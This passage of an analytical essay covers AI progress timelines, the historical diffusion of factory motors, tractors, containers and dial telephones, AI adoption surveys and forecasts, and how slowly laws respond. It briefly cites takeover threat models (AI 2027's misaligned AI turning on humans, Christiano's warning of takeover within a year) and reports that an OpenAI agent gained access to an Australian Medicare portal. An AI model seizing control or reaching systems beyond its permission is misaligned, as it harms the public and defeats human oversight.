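At 29 points a year, a two-month delay in releasing a model hides about five points of progress, more than the step from Fable 5 to Astra. The ranking is still roughly right if every company waits about equally long. But if one company waits six months and another waits one, the company that waits longer could be far ahead while seeming to be level or behind. Customers, governments and competitors wouldn't know, and competitors couldn't copy a method from a product they had never used. Yudkowsky expected this kind of secrecy from a decisive project, but the financial pressure to sell that Christiano described has so far kept the delays fairly short.

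An internal lead would also hide how much of the research AI was doing. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, and that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover internal use or don't specify which measurements companies must report. The August report shows how an official account can fall behind actual progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

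Even METR's inspection gives outsiders only partial information, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions also protect any lead Anthropic has.

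## How quickly firms and workers have absorbed automation

Even a method that every company is free to copy takes years to spread. Economists often measure this diffusion by the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, cites a survey of 265 innovations in which this usually took 15 to 30 years. The histories of electric motors, tractors, shipping containers and dial telephones help explain the delay, and some also show what happened to the people whose work disappeared.

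### Electric motors in factories

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling it. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

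In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines below, so the machines had to stand in rows along it. The shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if it broke, the whole room stopped. The first factories to go electric replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but the looms ran as before.

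Engineers later divided machines into groups, each with a short shaft and a motor, and eventually gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. Buildings could also be cheaper, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked too well to replace profitably. Electricity was also expensive until 1914–1917, when utility rates fell substantially in real terms. Then the war and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Companies now had a strong reason to save labour, and the investment climate favoured building new plants.

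Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Half of factory power was already electric before most of the benefit arrived. In Devine's figures, output rose by 64% over those ten years while hours worked fell by 5%, so the boom in production created no extra factory work overall. These totals don't show what happened to individual workers.

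### Tractors

The petrol tractors of the 1900s were enormous and could plough a field but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes the improvements that followed. The Bull of 1913 was small and agile, Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor, and the Farmall of 1924 could cultivate row crops and power the equipment it towed. Rubber tyres came in 1932, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them. Horses and mules disappeared much more slowly, from more than 26 million on American farms in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

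Manuelli and Seshadri's model shows that farmers' long delay in adopting tractors could have been rational. Many economists had concluded that farmers were too slow, because tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when they sold much faster. In the model, farmers can rent any machine and always choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and workers. Tractors still spread slowly, because they kept getting better and because farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled only between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they remained competitive while labour was cheap. The model fits well, but that doesn't prove that farmers had no trouble borrowing money or judging the new machines.

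Rapid progress in robotics could delay purchases for a while, because companies may save money by waiting for cheaper robots. Ignoring interest, if a robot costs $100,000 now and an equally good one will cost $70,000 next year, a company should wait unless the robot would save it more than $30,000 in the first year. Automation could also slow down if workers it displaced elsewhere became cheaper to hire. With software, companies have little reason to wait, because they can rent an AI model now and switch to a better one later without scrapping anything.

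Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year, equal to the work of about 1.7 million people. This accounts for roughly 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, traced individuals in the Midwest from the 1910 census to the 1930 census. Where farms had adopted tractors, people who were adult farm workers in 1910 were less likely to have a job 20 years later, and more of them had left the labour force. Those who were children on farms in 1910 were more likely to be doing farm work. Neither group strongly tended to move away. Eisner explains that tractors changed the skills farms needed, and young people could learn the new ones more easily. By 1940, the harm to older workers was smaller but still measurable.

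A bad economy made it harder for farm workers to adjust to mechanisation. Boone and Wilse-Samson find in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* that many workers who lost their jobs on mechanised farms during the Great Depression turned to subsistence farming. In better times, more of them would have found more productive work elsewhere.

### Shipping containers

A container saves little if workers have to unpack it at the dock. *Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua, 2014) describes the container as one part of a system that also needs suitable lorries, trains, ships, cranes and storage yards. The first container ship sailed from New Jersey in 1956, and most of the countries that adopted containers did so between 1966 and 1983.

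Countries adopted containers exceptionally fast, but firms within them were slower to ship their goods in containers. An earlier version of Rua's *Fixed Costs, Network Effects, and the International Diffusion of Containerization* (2012) finds that port construction followed the usual S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Containerized trade grew more slowly and closer to a straight line. A port could install a crane before many shippers had customers at other ports with cranes, and containers became more useful to each shipper as the network grew. A count of countries with container ports would therefore have overstated how far the technology had spread.

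Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018), in *The Local Impact of Containerization*, estimate that American counties near container ports grew by an additional 70% between 1950 and 2010. To separate the effect of containers from other advantages, they used the depth of each port before containers existed, since container ships need deeper water. Their estimate is for whole counties, so it doesn't show how individual workers fared. A docker who had spent 20 years loading sacks by hand may have gained nothing from new businesses near the port.

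### Telephone operators

Inventors had a working automatic telephone exchange by the early 1890s, but the last American Bell telephones did not switch to dialling until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) why AT&T, which owned the Bell network, took so long. The company experimented with automatic equipment in 1902 and found that operators were still cheaper and better.

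Manual telephone service became more expensive as the network grew. A hundred subscribers can form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 can form about 50 million. Operators had to learn more switchboard positions, and more calls had to pass through several operators. In 1917, AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities but not for smaller ones with a single exchange. The share of Bell telephones with dials reached 32% by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The Depression slowed the conversion to dial service, and wartime limits on copper stopped it.

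Telephone companies took two to three years to prepare an exchange for automation, because they needed regulatory approval, equipment, dial telephones for customers, and new numbers and directories. The changeover took a few minutes, so automation was almost instantaneous in each small city but gradual across the country.

Feigenbaum and Gross compared small and medium-sized cities that had switched to dial telephones by 1940 with similar cities that had not. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. But the employment rate of young women didn't fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or took lower-paid jobs such as serving food. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for workers who had become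 easier to hire. Other jobs made up for less of the loss in manufacturing cities and in places the Depression had hit hard.

Women who were already operators did worse. The researchers followed them to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods. Operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other work in the telephone industry, while older women were more likely to leave the workforce.

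### Adjustment by generation

Britain's handloom weavers had a similar experience a century earlier. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) describes how factories rapidly destroyed their trade after 1815. The incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. The transition took about one generation, and the mass unemployment many people feared never came. The weavers' children could work in the mills or take new jobs, such as engineer or telegraph operator, that hardly any economist at the time had foreseen.

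How much automation hurts workers depends partly on how quickly they would have left the job anyway. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so an occupation could shrink by half in about 20 years through retirement alone. Telephone operators left much faster, at up to 40% a year. At that rate, a company that hired no replacements would have only 36% of its operators left after two years. But these departures included many women who had planned to stay only a short time, and operators who had hoped to make it a career still lost out.

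American farm employment fell by about 1.3% a year between 1910 and 1960, from 11.67 million full-time workers to 5.97 million. Even at that pace, tractors left adults worse off in the places that adopted them. Davidson forecasts three years between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, which would leave almost no time for a new generation of workers to replace the old one. Employers might take much longer than that to put AI to use, which would protect workers but also delay the benefits.

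The historical cases are also weaker evidence about AI that can do many jobs at once. Telephone operators were about 2% of the female workforce in 1920, and the machines that connected calls could not type letters. If one AI system could do both jobs, a displaced operator could not avoid competing with it by becoming a secretary. New occupations could still appear, but they would have to be ones AI could not quickly learn.

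### The argument for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on this kind of history. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* calls AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They distinguish invention, application and diffusion. A better way of training language models is an invention, and a program that uses such a model to read customs forms is an application. Diffusion happens when freight companies rely on the program, reorganise their offices around it and decide who pays when it makes a mistake. A laboratory can improve the model in a month without speeding up that reorganisation.

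In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". The main reason is that organisations, habits and laws change slowly, especially where errors are dangerous. A hospital, for example, can learn how a diagnostic system fails in daily use only by using it carefully for some time. Electrification fits this account well, since factories needed new layouts as well as new motors.

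One objection is that AI has spread unusually fast. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a factory owner in 1890 needed wiring and a power station for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a later guide that immediate access is different from meaningful use, according to daily.dev's summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a summary once a week has adopted AI, but the firm still works as it did before.

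oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair criticism of any argument that relies only on the early part of the curve. Electric motors had little effect on productivity for decades and then changed nearly every industry within ten years. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks whether "normal" is the right word if Narayanan and Kapoor also think that something like AGI could develop over the next few decades. When machines replaced muscles, people could turn to mental work, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines took over that as well.

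Another objection is that AI may help to install itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's records, test the connection and train the staff. This could remove much of the delay in adopting AI for office work. In the telephone case, AI could have quickly drawn up the new numbers and directories, but it could not have manufactured the switches, delivered the dial telephones or given regulatory approval.

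The prediction that adoption will take decades is therefore strongest for work that needs new equipment, permits or trust, and weakest for work people already do entirely on a computer.

### How firms are using AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau has changed the question, and figures from before and after the change aren't comparable, but these two come from the same version.

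This is enough for a rough comparison with earlier technologies if AI use follows an S-shaped curve and eventually reaches every firm. At 18%, there were 0.22 users for every non-user, and at 22% there were 0.28. Going from 10% to 90% means going from one user for every nine non-users to nine users for every one, an 81-fold increase. At the recent pace, that takes about 12 years. Because the published shares are rounded, the answer could be anywhere from 9 to 16. Most of the other figures come from studies that Manuelli and Seshadri cite:

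| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Steam locomotives | 54 |
| Electric motors in US factories (estimated from the shares for 1899 and 1929) | About 30 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| Basic oxygen furnaces in steelmaking | More than 20 |
| AI in US firms (extrapolated) | About 12 |
| Hybrid maize | 4 to 12 |

AI is spreading faster than most of these technologies, but its speed is not unprecedented. An AI subscription fits into an existing office as easily as hybrid maize fit into existing farms, where farmers could plant it in the same fields with much the same equipment. The Census figure also counts a firm that uses one chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI, whereas the figures for electric motors measured the share of power they supplied, a much more demanding test.

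Large companies report moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This could be an early stage like the one before 1919, when factories had motors but not yet the layouts that made them profitable. It could also be that many of the agents aren't worth much, and we can't tell which from a survey of profits. Competition could also hide the benefit, if every firm cuts its costs and passes the savings on to customers.

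Software development is a better test because researchers can count what programmers produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). By the bottleneck formula, if coding becomes 2.8 times faster and nothing else speeds up, releases rise by 30% when coding was originally about 36% of the work. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks. One would therefore expect even a large improvement in coding to have a small effect on releases.

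The weak growth in downloads is harder to dismiss. The extra programs may not have been very useful, or people may have had limited time to try new software. Either way, counting code would greatly overstate what AI has added to the economy so far.

### Young workers and AI

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did not find widespread job losses, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*).

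This may still fit the historical pattern, in which newcomers adapted and experienced workers suffered. Young women also lost most of the operator jobs in cities that switched to dialling, but they did well overall because they found other work. A gap within exposed occupations doesn't measure whether today's young people are also finding other work, since a junior programmer who becomes an electrician widens the gap without being unemployed.

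Employers may also have cut junior hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher borrowing costs. If AI is the cause, the pattern fits a technology that can do well-defined tasks but still needs someone to choose them and check the results. Beginners traditionally do such tasks and learn from them how to do senior jobs. A company that stops hiring beginners saves money now but may run short of experienced staff in ten years, unless AI can do their work by then.

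### Diffusion inside AI companies

This evidence is about how quickly AI changes the economy at large. It is much less informative about AI research, which a small number of companies do mainly on computers. An AI company that builds a better coding agent can give it to its own engineers the same day. The company needs no sales contract or new factory layout, and the people who trained the model can fix many of its faults. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its development work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months. This measure counts work instead of firms, so it can't be compared directly with the Census figures, but such a rapid change across an entire economy would be very surprising.

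Adoption can be slow even when there are few decision-makers. AT&T controlled most American telephones and owned the company that made its equipment, and its engineers recommended automatic switching from 1917. The company still took about 60 years to finish the conversion, because it had to replace physical equipment exchange by exchange. AI companies can avoid most of this delay when they change their software, but not when they need new data centres or chip factories.

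They can also run into the bottleneck that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, if AI writes far more research code than people can evaluate. But better models could remove that limit without any adoption by other industries.

Slow diffusion could still hold back AI research by reducing its funding. AI companies buy chips partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors who expect future revenue. If most firms took 20 years to find profitable uses for AI, investors might stop paying for ever larger data centres long before then. A company close to automating its own research might still do so with the chips it already had, but the loss of funding might stop one that needed several more generations of hardware.

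## What surveys and forecasters expect

The history of tractors and telephones shows how long people take to adopt a machine that works, but not when machines will be able to do everything people can. Most writers rely on AI researchers and forecasters to estimate that date. Surveys are usually about when AI will reach some level of ability. Far fewer are about how suddenly it will get there or when robots will do physical work.

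### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. In 2016, the combined answer to the first question was 2061. The later editions gave these dates:

| Edition | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
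|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 edition of the AI Impacts survey as the largest of its kind. AI Impacts collected answers for the 2024 edition in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers also predate most of the progress in coding agents, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

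### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the two dates is strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a plumber can also do the plumber's job. The second date should therefore be no later than the first.

Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. If so, the gap would be a forecast of slow diffusion and would support the case for gradual automation. But the wording of the questions doesn't fit this explanation, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) instructs respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, though many would have had to do so to add 56 years.

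A more likely explanation is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" is abstract, but before the question about all occupations, AI Impacts asks about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and has respondents name one that machines will take over among the last. Someone who has just thought of a hard case may well give a later date. Wording also affects estimates for the same milestone. Some respondents give the year in which the chance reaches 50%, while others give the chance by a certain year, and Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years. That is much less than the 56-year gap, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

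In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect people to build AI that is better than humans at everything, including AI research, and then leave it mostly unused for generations. He suspects they assumed the world would keep developing at its normal pace and didn't think much further. This criticism is convincing, because a respondent who had worked out how better and cheaper AI researchers would change technology could hardly put two generations between building such AI and using it widely. The gap is therefore weak evidence for a slow transition.

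AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and recommends reporting a range, from a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The 55 years between these dates measure uncertainty about when full automation will become feasible, not how long the transition will take. Every respondent could expect the transition to take one year and still be unsure which year it will be.

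### Questions about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion in which AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. This question bears much more directly on the speed of the transition than either date does.

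The median respondent in 2022 also gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of outperforming them at every task. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a similar result from a survey in 2012 and 2013, in which experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. Many of these researchers evidently thought the transition could take decades, though neither answer rules out a transition of two years.

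Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees mostly agreed that AI would go gradually from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers see unreleased systems but also work among people who expect rapid progress, so it's hard to say which group is better placed to judge.

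The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% thought that AI able to improve itself with little human help already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. With so few respondents, these figures could be off by eight or nine percentage points even if the sample was random. The 26% figure is also hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic a month later. According to The Indian Express, human researchers there were still in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant. Some respondents probably counted any AI that helps to build AI as self-improving.

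### Panels, markets and robots

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, the public and experienced forecasters for specific numerical predictions and checks their accuracy over time, according to a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Its panel made its latest AGI forecast in April and May 2026. In this forecast, AGI means AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which leaves out manual work.

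*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If they do, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% if half of the 80% falls before then.

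Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, their median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The second milestone includes a robotics test in which the system must assemble a detailed model car from instructions. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts for such milestones, even those that include robotics, have moved from about 50 years away to about five.

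The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates is one of the few indications of how much longer forecasters expect physical ability to take. But the second milestone also has harder written tests, so robotics may account for only part of the gap. Its physical test is to assemble one model car on a table, which is much easier than wiring a new factory, so a single system could pass while nearly all building work remained manual.

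*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, also covers the physical economy. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by early 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned version could move against humans as early as 2030, because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. That would mean a sudden transition in software, followed about two years later by an industrial one.

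Kokotajlo has since proposed slowing AI down. Under his plan, as described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan shows how quickly he thinks machines could take over work even if AI is slowed down, though it isn't a forecast of what will happen.

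In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separates what AI is able to do from what it is used for. He gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs. He then gives a 25% chance that it would take less than three years for AI to actually do half of them, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. He compares this to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. The second estimate is relevant to gradual automation, and it would still matter if AGI arrived suddenly.

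### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

When *AI 2027* came out, co-author Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought an intelligence explosion was as likely as not, had already moved to 2028, though 2027 was still the single most likely year. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and spreads the other 50% over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the cumulative chance reaches 50% only at the end of 2028.

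In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group assumed AI research would speed up less before that point. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the new central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. In November 2025, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had declared the scenario dead and written that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

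The AI Futures Project then moved its dates slightly earlier in its August 2026 update, and much earlier in response to METR's November report on Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the project's forecasters now expected an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had expected it around 2030. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

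The new evidence concerned the speed-up before full automation, the same factor that had pushed the dates back in December, so the direction of the update was reasonable. Its size is harder to defend, because METR's estimate covers one company and has a wide range that allows both a modest speed-up and a very large one. Mowshowitz puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

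Christiano has also changed his forecast. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance that AI powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in November 2026 that very rapid progress was coming very soon and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

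Christiano has also put the probability of a fast takeoff, by his output test, at roughly 30%, which leaves about 70% for a slow one. The November warning of a takeover within the next twelve months fits a fast takeoff better, because world output is growing far too slowly to complete a four-year doubling in that time.

### The record so far

Experts have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. By July 2026, Claude agents were already doing all the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' research trials, which is probably a harder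 task than fine-tuning a model.

People who follow AI closely made the same mistake. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, compared with METR's estimate of about 2. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to benchmark trends accelerating as much as they did. One such surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, but several forecasters erred in the same direction.

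Forecasts of fast progress have done worse on practical work. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", comparable to Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this happening by early 2027 at around 6%. Redwood's doubts look sound, since by August 2026 Claude had not fully automated any of Anthropic's own development work.

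Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could finish at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Yet in the same month, Lifland and his colleagues calculated that the speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

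Naam and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because Naam measures how well AI does real work, while the project measures how fast benchmark scores are rising. Naam's records are closer to what matters for automating jobs. But they come from different companies and include little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't published comparable detail. They therefore can't show that the acceleration at Anthropic is an illusion.

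Very few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses, but they also argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. The methods are less independent than that suggests. Surveyed researchers, Metaculus users and modellers all see the same benchmark results, and in November 2026 a single METR report led several prominent forecasters to revise their forecasts at once, so an error in its estimate would affect all of those forecasts.

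### Why a date doesn't settle the question of a jump

Surveys that ask only when AGI will arrive don't distinguish people who expect a gradual transition from people who expect a sudden one. Someone might answer 2035 because they extend today's trends and expect AI to do slightly more of the work every year. Someone else might give the same date because they think today's methods will stall until somebody finds a missing idea, after which AI will improve enormously in a few months.

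If AGI arrives later, it could also arrive more suddenly. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough. A breakthrough might take decades, and if Ngo's argument about ideas and computing power is right, a later one would bring a larger jump.

Dates for two milestones are more useful, because the time between them is a forecast of speed. In the December 2025 model, superintelligence came 38 months after automated coding. The November 2026 forecasts imply that only months could separate automated AI research from the automation of all white-collar work. Even then, progress could be fast but continuous. To find out whether people expect a jump, a survey would need a question such as how likely a single new model is to raise the record on Epoch's index by 140 points, about ten years of progress at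 the recent rate.

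## What each path would demand of institutions

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, but we already have a record of how long governments take to respond to AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU published the law in July 2024, and it will take full effect in 2028. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through the negotiations, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

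### How long institutions take

The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

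The postponement took only eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The EU can evidently change a law quickly, but moving a date is much easier than setting up the authorities that should have been ready by the old deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. She wanted lighter duties for high-risk systems, so she isn't defending the original timetable.

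The delay mainly affects incremental automation. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. An employer that automates hiring gets another 16 months to comply. According to The Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date must follow these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply.

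American states have also left long gaps between passing laws and applying them. New York's RAISE Act, which covers safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models, passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law against discrimination by AI in employment took effect in January 2026, 17 months after the governor signed it.

Governments can also lose time before they learn of a problem. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after one of its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That delay was almost as long as the gap between the releases of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

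These delays would matter more if AI improved faster. The last two columns below give the amount of progress, in years at today's pace, that would fit into each one:

| Process | Time taken | At twice today's pace | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to publication | About 3 years | 6 years | 30 years |
| A two-year legislative process | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
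| RAISE Act, from the legislature's vote to its start date | About 1.5 years | 3 years | 15 years |
| The EU's postponement | 8 months | 1.3 years | 7 years |
| OpenAI's notice to Australia | 84 days | 5.5 months | 2.3 years |

The last column uses the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues estimate AI progress would reach about 17 months after AI takes over all AI research. Progress would be much slower at first. In their calculation, the first 12 months bring only about 17 months' worth of progress at today's pace, and the next five bring nearly two years' worth. A legislature would therefore have some time if it started work in the first month, but very little if it waited for unmistakable evidence.

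Hospitals and factories would adopt new systems more slowly than laboratories produced them, so twenty years of AI progress wouldn't necessarily mean twenty years of social change. Laws could still fall behind, because a bill has to specify which systems it covers and what they must not do. The AI Act needed a new chapter after less than two years of progress at an ordinary pace.

### Seeing an acceleration from outside

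Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, conclude that governments must prepare before an acceleration begins. They want policymakers to find out how far AI research has been automated, develop ways to control its pace, and get society ready for the effects.

Governments would require companies to send standard reports to officials and outside auditors. The reports could show how each company divides its research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for automated researchers. These figures would help settle whether a chip shortage could stop an intelligence explosion, a question Whitfill and Wu's data left open. Companies could also report AI's share of research contributions, how quickly their algorithms are improving, who approves wider internal use of a new system, and any incidents.

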